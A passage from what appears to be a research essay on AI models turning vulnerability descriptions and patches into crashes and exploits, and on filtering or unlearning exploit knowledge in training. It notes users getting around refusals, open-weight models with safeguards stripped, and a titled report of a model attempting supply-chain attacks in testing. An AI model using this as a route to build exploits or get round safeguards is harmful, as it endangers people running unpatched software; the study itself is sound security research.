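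The agents had the most trouble with complicated inputs. When the benchmark's own crashing input was under 10 bytes, GPT-4.1 succeeded 43.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 55.3%. When it was over 100 bytes, as it was for about two-thirds of the flaws, they succeeded only about 10% of the time. A long input often means that the program runs many checks on a file before it reaches the faulty line, and the agent has to satisfy all of them.

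In one successful run, the description named a function that reads a certain type of image and gave the condition that makes it fail, but the agent still had to make an image that triggered the failure. It searched the code for the function and learned how the program reads the relevant part of the file. It then found an ordinary image among the project's test files and studied its format. The agent's first malformed image had no effect, but a slightly changed version crashed the program.

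The description saved the agent from searching a large program. The median program in CyberGym has 387,491 lines of code, and finding one particular line takes 19 yes-or-no questions if each answer rules out half of the remaining lines. Specifying a 100-byte input takes 800 such questions. That comparison exaggerates the difficulty of finding a working input, because many different inputs will usually trigger the same flaw. Still, a 24-word description can't contain the input, so the agent has to work out the missing information from the program's code by reasoning and testing its guesses.

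An explanation helps an attacker more when he can't see the code or run a private copy, because it gives him information he couldn't easily get elsewhere. Planner's customers, for example, can't read its deletion function, and testing it would show up in the log.

Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from public reports. So a good expert could already rebuild a crash from a description within a day, and language models mainly make this cheaper and available to more people. Fang and colleagues estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80 with their agent and $25 with a human expert, assuming the expert needed half an hour. At the same hourly rate, five hours of expert work would cost $250, though many of the flaws Fang and colleagues used were probably easier than those in the 2018 study.

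### Public entries and patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, asked 17 models to write exploits for 68 known flaws, varying the amount of public information they provided instead of the code. The models answered once, without running anything. There were six levels of information. At the lowest, a model got only the text of the CVE entry. The next level added the entry's identifier, and later levels added details from the US vulnerability database, security advisories from GitHub (a site where programmers share code), or both. The highest level also included related material from GitHub.

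All the models did better with more information. Their scores improved most when the researchers added the vulnerability database's details, then mostly levelled off. In CyberGym, a little information about the flaw also helped a lot, but scores kept rising when the agent also had information about where the program crashed and how the programmers repaired it. The later levels of information in the study by Chen and colleagues may have repeated information the models already had.

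Chen and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, compare each exploit with a published one and grade it on eight criteria worth 26 points in total. The scores don't show how many exploits worked, because the criteria include documentation and avoiding harmful side effects, which can earn points even for a useless exploit. On 46 flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 17.0 points, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 6.6. The two criteria most closely related to whether an exploit would work are how accurately it targets the flaw and whether it would work reliably. On these, o3 got 6.3 of 10 points and Qwen3-8B got 1.8. GPT-5 scored only 4.1 overall, probably because it often refused. In the researchers' early tests, it refused more than 82% of such requests.

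Chen and colleagues then trained the small model on rewritten exploits for more than 4,500 flaws. Its score for remote code execution rose from 6.6 to 9.4, but its score for path traversal, which lets someone reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use, fell from 13.5 to 10.2. The researchers suspect that path traversal attacks follow simple patterns that a model can memorize, while remote code execution requires longer reasoning. That would explain why the examples helped with remote code execution, but not why they hurt with path traversal. The results suggest that a short description of a path traversal flaw gives even a small model much of what it needs to rebuild the attack.

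A patch also reveals the flaw it fixes, and defenders can't keep it secret because customers have to install it. Attackers have long compared programs before and after an update to find the flaw. The median patch in CyberGym changes seven lines in one file, so anyone who can read the code can immediately identify the faulty component and often infer what triggers the flaw. In *ExploitBench*, nearly every agent that received the patch managed to run the faulty code.

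Most Windows updates don't include source code, but this may not hide the flaws they fix for long. Akamai's *Patch Wednesday* describes a system of several AI agents that analyses Microsoft's monthly security updates and reports the cause of each flaw, including how an attacker could reach and trigger it. Akamai, which sells security services, says the system produced these reports successfully more than 80% of the time without human help, and that they are useful for defence or offence. A correct report would give a reader the condition that triggers the flaw, but the success rate doesn't measure how often someone could build an exploit from such a report.

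This weakens the case for vague security notices. If an attacker can work out the faulty component and the triggering condition from the patch, leaving them out of the notice slows him only a little. The omission may hurt defenders more, since a company with hundreds of updates to install needs to know which are urgent. The argument is weaker for flaws in hosted services such as Planner, where customers never receive a patch that an attacker could study.

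### How long a level stays safe

In mid-2025, a publisher could have released a CyberGym description without the crashing input and expected that even the best models would usually fail to rebuild it. This has changed quickly. The table combines the original results with scores that AI companies later reported:

| Model | Date | Flaws reproduced from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Mid-2025 | 17.9% |
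| GPT-5, with more reasoning | August 2025 | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 83% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | June 2026 | 85.6% |

Withholding the crashing input would have stopped Sonnet 4 in 82% of cases but Mythos Preview in only 17%. The descriptions were the same, but Mythos Preview was better at supplying the details they left out.

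The scores aren't strictly comparable. Wang and colleagues limited agents to 100 steps, switched off most models' extended reasoning, and tested GPT-5's higher reasoning setting on only 300 flaws, while the companies chose their own conditions. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 reproduced 7.7% of those 300 flaws, so some of the later improvement may come from letting models reason for longer. Better software around the model also helps. Tencent (2026) attributes a difference of 15.3 percentage points to the design of its system rather than to the underlying model alone. TrendAI, a security vendor, claims a score more than 12 points above the 84.5% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and says 30% of its proofs required no calls to a language model.

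That last figure is less surprising than it seems, because every flaw in CyberGym came from Google's fuzzing service, so a fuzzer had already triggered each one without a description or any understanding of the program. The benchmark leaves out flaws that fuzzers miss, which may be harder to reproduce, and access-control flaws, which are often easier.

Memorized training data may also have raised the scores. Wang and colleagues compared results on flaws published before and after each model's training data ended, and found no significant difference for the four models they could test. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones, a gap that could easily be chance. This check is hard to repeat on current models because the newest flaw in the benchmark dates from April 2025.

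depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that the benchmark is nearly used up. Several companies now claim more than 90%, and some of the remaining failures reflect faults in the tests, such as descriptions that don't match the patch. The difference between 90% and 95% may therefore mean very little. depthfirst sells security tools, but it was criticizing a test on which its competitors advertise their scores, and its technical complaints are plausible. It recommends newer tests such as CyberGym-E2E, in which agents have to find a flaw, prove it and repair it.

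A crash is still not an exploit, and CyberGym scores are a poor guide to whether a model can turn one into the other. GPT-5.5 reproduced 81.8% of the benchmark's flaws, nearly as many as Mythos Preview, but it was much worse at taking over V8 in *ExploitBench*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, attributes some of the confusion about the gap between the two models to nearly saturated benchmarks like CyberGym.

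The difficulty of turning a crash into an exploit may not protect anyone for much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored perfectly on *ExploitBench*, about half a year after Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cautions that the test supplies the patches and debugging tools and gives the model five attempts at each flaw. It also notes OpenAI's warning that the model may have known some of the flaws from training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed V8 flaws, and reports that Astra still ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

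Companies can restrict access to their strongest models, but this only delays attackers for a limited time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. The best of them, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was about as good as Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 on longer ones, so it was four to seven months behind. If it does as well as those models on CyberGym, it can turn roughly half to two-thirds of the descriptions into a crash.

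Nobody can reliably take back a published explanation, and some companies leave known flaws unrepaired for years. A publisher therefore has to judge an explanation by the models that will exist while people still run the faulty software, not only by today's. If an explanation of the thumbnail flaw is safe only because current models can't build the picture, it may become dangerous before every company has installed the repair.

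### Where developers draw the line

A developer could try to limit the detail a model gives, for instance by letting it explain the triggering condition but not write an exploit. For the thumbnail flaw, this would hinder a weak attacker, though a strong model could write the exploit from the explanation. For the missing ownership check, it would give almost no protection. Refusing to explain the triggering condition as well would protect more, but reviewers and maintainers would lose what they most need from the model.

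Developers increasingly base access on who the user is. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*, OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber only to verified defenders, and the model refuses fewer requests than the standard models. OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, now has separate tiers, which The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) describes as Daybreak Red for authorized offensive testing and Daybreak Blue for defenders.

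The defenders' tier doesn't appear to exclude exploits. OpenAI notes that Astra's published results on the newer V8 flaws reflect what the model can do with Daybreak Blue access, not in its default configuration. So OpenAI seems to think some defenders need a model that can build attacks, or at least can be trusted with one.

Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This is a fair complaint if they need to prove flaws or test defences. If they only need a correct explanation of a flaw, a model that stops after explaining what triggers it would serve them nearly as well as an unrestricted one.

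## What models trained without hazardous content can still recognize

A model that refuses to write exploits still retains what it learned about them, and users sometimes find ways around the refusal. A developer could instead keep exploit code out of the training data. No one appears to have published an experiment that does this and then measures what the model can still recognize. The developers that *Deep Ignorance* lists as filtering harmful content did not report precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. The closest evidence comes from experiments on biology, medicine and offensive language, and from attempts to remove security knowledge from trained models.

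### Models that never read about dangerous biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the text and the others on filtered text. A language model compiled the filter's keyword list from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. The stricter filter used only the keywords and removed 8% to 9% of all documents. A milder version added a small classifier in the last stage of training, so it removed only 5% of that stage's documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

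The researchers tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never sees the options together, and they check which answer it gives the highest probability.

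On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models that had undergone circuit breaking, a post-training treatment that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

Picking the right answer from four options is a kind of recognition, so the filter weakened recognition as well as recall. That fits the experiments with invented facts, in which models needed some exposure to a fact before they could judge it. The general tests also left out virology because it overlaps too much with the hazardous questions, but a doctor trying to recognize an unusual infection would care about virology more than anything the tests covered. The equivalent in security would be to remove exploit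 code from the training data and then test the model on every subject except computer security.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 305 million tokens of the same kind of biology text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected only by treatments after training. One of those treatments, circuit breaking, wore off even when the researchers trained the models further on harmless Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

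This resistance would probably be weaker for exploits. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many, and they expect an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training data. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. But many exploits are already public, so an attacker could download a collection for almost nothing and train a filtered model on it.

Filtered models can still use hazardous information given to them. On 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, they did well when the prompt included the abstract, while models with circuit breaking resisted answering.

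The test was easy, though, because the researchers had asked for questions that a nonexpert could answer trivially with the abstract at hand. It mostly shows that the models could understand a text they were given. An analyst investigating a strange login doesn't know which document describes the attack, and there may not be one.

### Models that never read the medical passages

Filtering out whole documents works poorly for exploit code, because the code often appears within explanations that defenders could use. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They couldn't train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, using models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

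To identify medical tokens, the researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable topics. They found about 600 medical features and labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They used these labels to train a classifier that took little compute to run on the whole training set. The classifier read the text on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computer security.

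The study tested two ways of filtering the medical tokens. Removal replaced each one with a placeholder. Loss masking let the model read the medical tokens, but its predictions of them did not count toward the training loss.

Removal worked better. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. On questions from Indian and American medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance, while their scores in other subjects barely changed, apart from a slight loss in biology. Their written answers to health questions were mostly wrong, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

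Despite this, the models could tell when a text was medical. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activity to separate medical tokens from others did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. The largest models were also trained to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

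But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the models had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to recognize the removed subject but not to distinguish topics within it. Similarly, someone who can't read Finnish can often recognize the language without being able to tell a recipe from a contract.

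A model trained without exploit code might recognize that a file contains something like an exploit. That would help it refuse requests and might help it decide which files to pass to an expert. But a defender usually needs to know more, such as whether a script is an attack or a tester's harmless proof of concept, and which flaw it uses.

Much malicious code also contains nothing unfamiliar. The fake Planner import tool opens a file and sends data to a server. Both steps are common in legitimate programs, and only the combination is suspicious. Rathi and Radford point out that toxic language is similar, since a model will have seen the individual words in harmless contexts. Experiments on toxicity may therefore be a better guide to security than those on medicine.

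### Models that saw less toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured production and recognition separately. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text after removing documents that an automatic rater considered toxic, meaning profane, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit. They then measured how often each model produced toxic text. To test recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples and had it identify toxic text in four collections. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all the data:

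| Training data removed | Identifying toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| 5.1% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| 14.2% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| 24.2% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| 39.2% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text became worse at identifying it, but their tendency to produce it fell far more. Removing the least toxic 8% of the data instead raised identification by 1.4% and production by 15.6%.

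The averages understate the loss of recognition. Under the strictest filter, the score on one collection fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 out of 100. On the hardest collection, made up of adversarial examples, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6, which widened the gap to a perfect score by about half. Defenders face the same kind of difficulty when attackers disguise malware.

The labelled examples probably also helped, because the filtered models could learn from them what the filter had removed, much as a malware classifier learns from fresh samples. Without them, a model might have been worse at identifying toxic text.

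The strictest filter also removed almost two-fifths of the training data, and training on less text could hurt recognition regardless of what was removed. The smaller dataset probably isn't the main explanation, because models got better at identifying toxic text when Longpre and colleagues removed more than half of the data for poor quality.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided that problem by keeping the amount of clean text constant. They trained models with about a billion parameters on this text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The posts made up from 0% to 25% of the training data, and the models got steadily better at detecting toxic text as that share rose. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity also became more accurate, but only by about one percentage point on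 average between 0% and 25%.

The extra toxic text also made the models easier to control. Without any correction, the model with 10% toxic data scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity on one test, and the clean model scored 41.4. The researchers then steered both models by shifting their internal activity in a direction associated with harmless text. Weak steering lowered the score of the model with toxic data to 16.3, but the clean model's score only fell to 36.3. Beyond 10%, additional toxic data made steering less effective.

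The models that were better at producing toxic text were also better at recognizing it, which Ledin could cite as some support for his view. But a language model learns to read and write in the same way, by predicting the next token, so Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether their models got better at recognizing toxic text because they had practised producing it or because they had seen more examples.

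A toxicity filter removes examples of what the model later has to identify, whereas a filter for exploit code would leave most malware and nearly all faulty code in the training data. Recognition might therefore suffer less, at least for tasks that don't involve reading an exploit.

### Making a finished model forget security

Unlearning is meant to suppress knowledge that a model already has. Researchers often test it with WMDP, which includes 1,987 cybersecurity questions, according to *ICCU* (2026). They check for side effects with MMLU, a general test of roughly 14,000 questions on 57 subjects.

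In the best recent result, unlearning appears to suppress security knowledge with little loss of general knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters. On Zephyr-7B, an older open model, the method lowered the score on the security questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, about the level of guessing. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%.

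MMLU is too broad to show what a defender may have lost, though. If 100 of its questions concerned computer security and the model's score on them fell from 60% to 25%, the overall score would drop by only a quarter of a percentage point.

The hazardous questions aren't all hazardous, either. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), the researchers read 128 of them and judged 20 to be harmless, such as which command compresses files or changes a file's permissions. A defender needs that knowledge to make sense of an ordinary log. An ideal unlearning method would leave a model guessing on the other 108 questions but as good as before on these 20. For the model they studied, which started at 58%, this gives:

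target score = (108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 ≈ 30%

The same calculation for Zephyr gives about 28%, or 37% if it knew all the harmless answers before unlearning. It scored below both after unlearning. The difference from 28% could be chance, but the method probably removed some ordinary computing knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge.

Other methods have had more trouble. *SHRED* (2026) tests unlearning that uses no examples of the knowledge to keep. The method lowered the score on WMDP's security questions by only 3 to 5 points, and harsher settings made the MMLU score collapse. The researchers blame a mismatch between the unlearning texts and the questions, and consider WMDP outside the method's intended use.

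A lower score in these three studies means that the model is worse at picking out the right answer. None of them tested whether it had become worse at writing exploits, so they provide little evidence about its ability to carry out attacks. Unlearning is also easier to reverse than filtering. When Rathi and Radford retaught medicine to their largest models, undoing a leading unlearning method took about a thirteenth as much text as undoing token removal.

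### The missing experiment

The direct test would compare twin models that differ only in whether their training data included exploit code. A token filter would remove exploits and proofs of concept but keep the surrounding explanations, CVE entries, patches and descriptions of malware. Both twins would train on the same number of tokens, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues achieved by repeating some text in the filtered models' training data. Later training must not bring the exploits back, for instance by giving both twins the same hacking exercises or by rewarding only the successes typical of the unfiltered twin.

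Researchers should also train a third model, removing from its training data an equal amount of other low-level code chosen without regard to security. If the filtered model judged code worse than the unfiltered one, comparing it with the third model would show whether the cause was the missing exploit code in particular or just less practice with difficult code.

The models would then take tests of each recognition task and of production:

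| Task | What the model receives | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an intrusion | Logs from a replica network with staged attacks and harmless oddities, plus facts about the network | Recall and precision at a realistic base rate |
| Classifying a file | Sandbox reports on programs that appeared after training | Recall at a fixed rate of false alarms, with new malware families counted separately |
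| Judging code | A faulty function and its repaired version, shown separately | Credit only for flagging the first and clearing the second |
| Explaining an attack | The code and the logs | Whether the account gives the right cause, damage and repair |
| Producing an attack | A description of a flaw and a test copy of the program | How far the model gets, from a crash to a working exploit on a defended copy |

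The recognition tests should not require an exploit, unlike the Detect task in *BountyBench*. The models should work offline, because a search engine could give the filtered model the code that the filter removed from its training data.

Each test should run three times, first without reference documents, then with general descriptions of attack techniques, and finally with exploits for similar flaws. The documents shouldn't contain the answer, as the abstracts in *Deep Ignorance* did. If general descriptions restored the filtered model's ability to recognize attacks but not to write them, a developer could safely give defenders that model and a reference library. If the model could write new exploits after reading a few old ones, filtering would protect only against attackers who couldn't find old exploits.

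The results could be hard to interpret if the filtered twin lost both abilities. Ledin would say that it couldn't recognize attacks because it couldn't build them, but it might only have needed to see examples. Loss masking could separate these explanations. A fourth model would have exploits in its training data but wouldn't be trained to predict them. If it recognized attacks as well as the unfiltered twin but couldn't write them, seeing exploits would be enough for recognition. If it recognized them less well, the result would be less clear, because a model may also learn to understand text by predicting it.

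If the filter weakened neither ability, it would have achieved nothing, and Zhuo and colleagues would be right that a capable model can work out attacks on its own.

The main obstacle to this experiment is cost. Models like those in *Deep Ignorance* are probably too weak to write serious exploits even with unfiltered data, so both twins would fail and the comparison would be uninformative. The unfiltered twin has to be good at attacking, so only a few companies could afford the full experiment. They might save money by training one filtered model and then teaching a copy of it the code that was filtered out. Rathi and Radford think a developer could restore filtered material fairly efficiently, but the copy would learn about exploits last, so it wouldn't be an exact twin.

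The tests would also have to be much larger than most that security researchers use now. If filtering lowered a model's accuracy at judging code from 70% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,400 pieces of code per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer if both models judged the same code. With the 40 flaws in *BountyBench*, they would almost certainly miss it.
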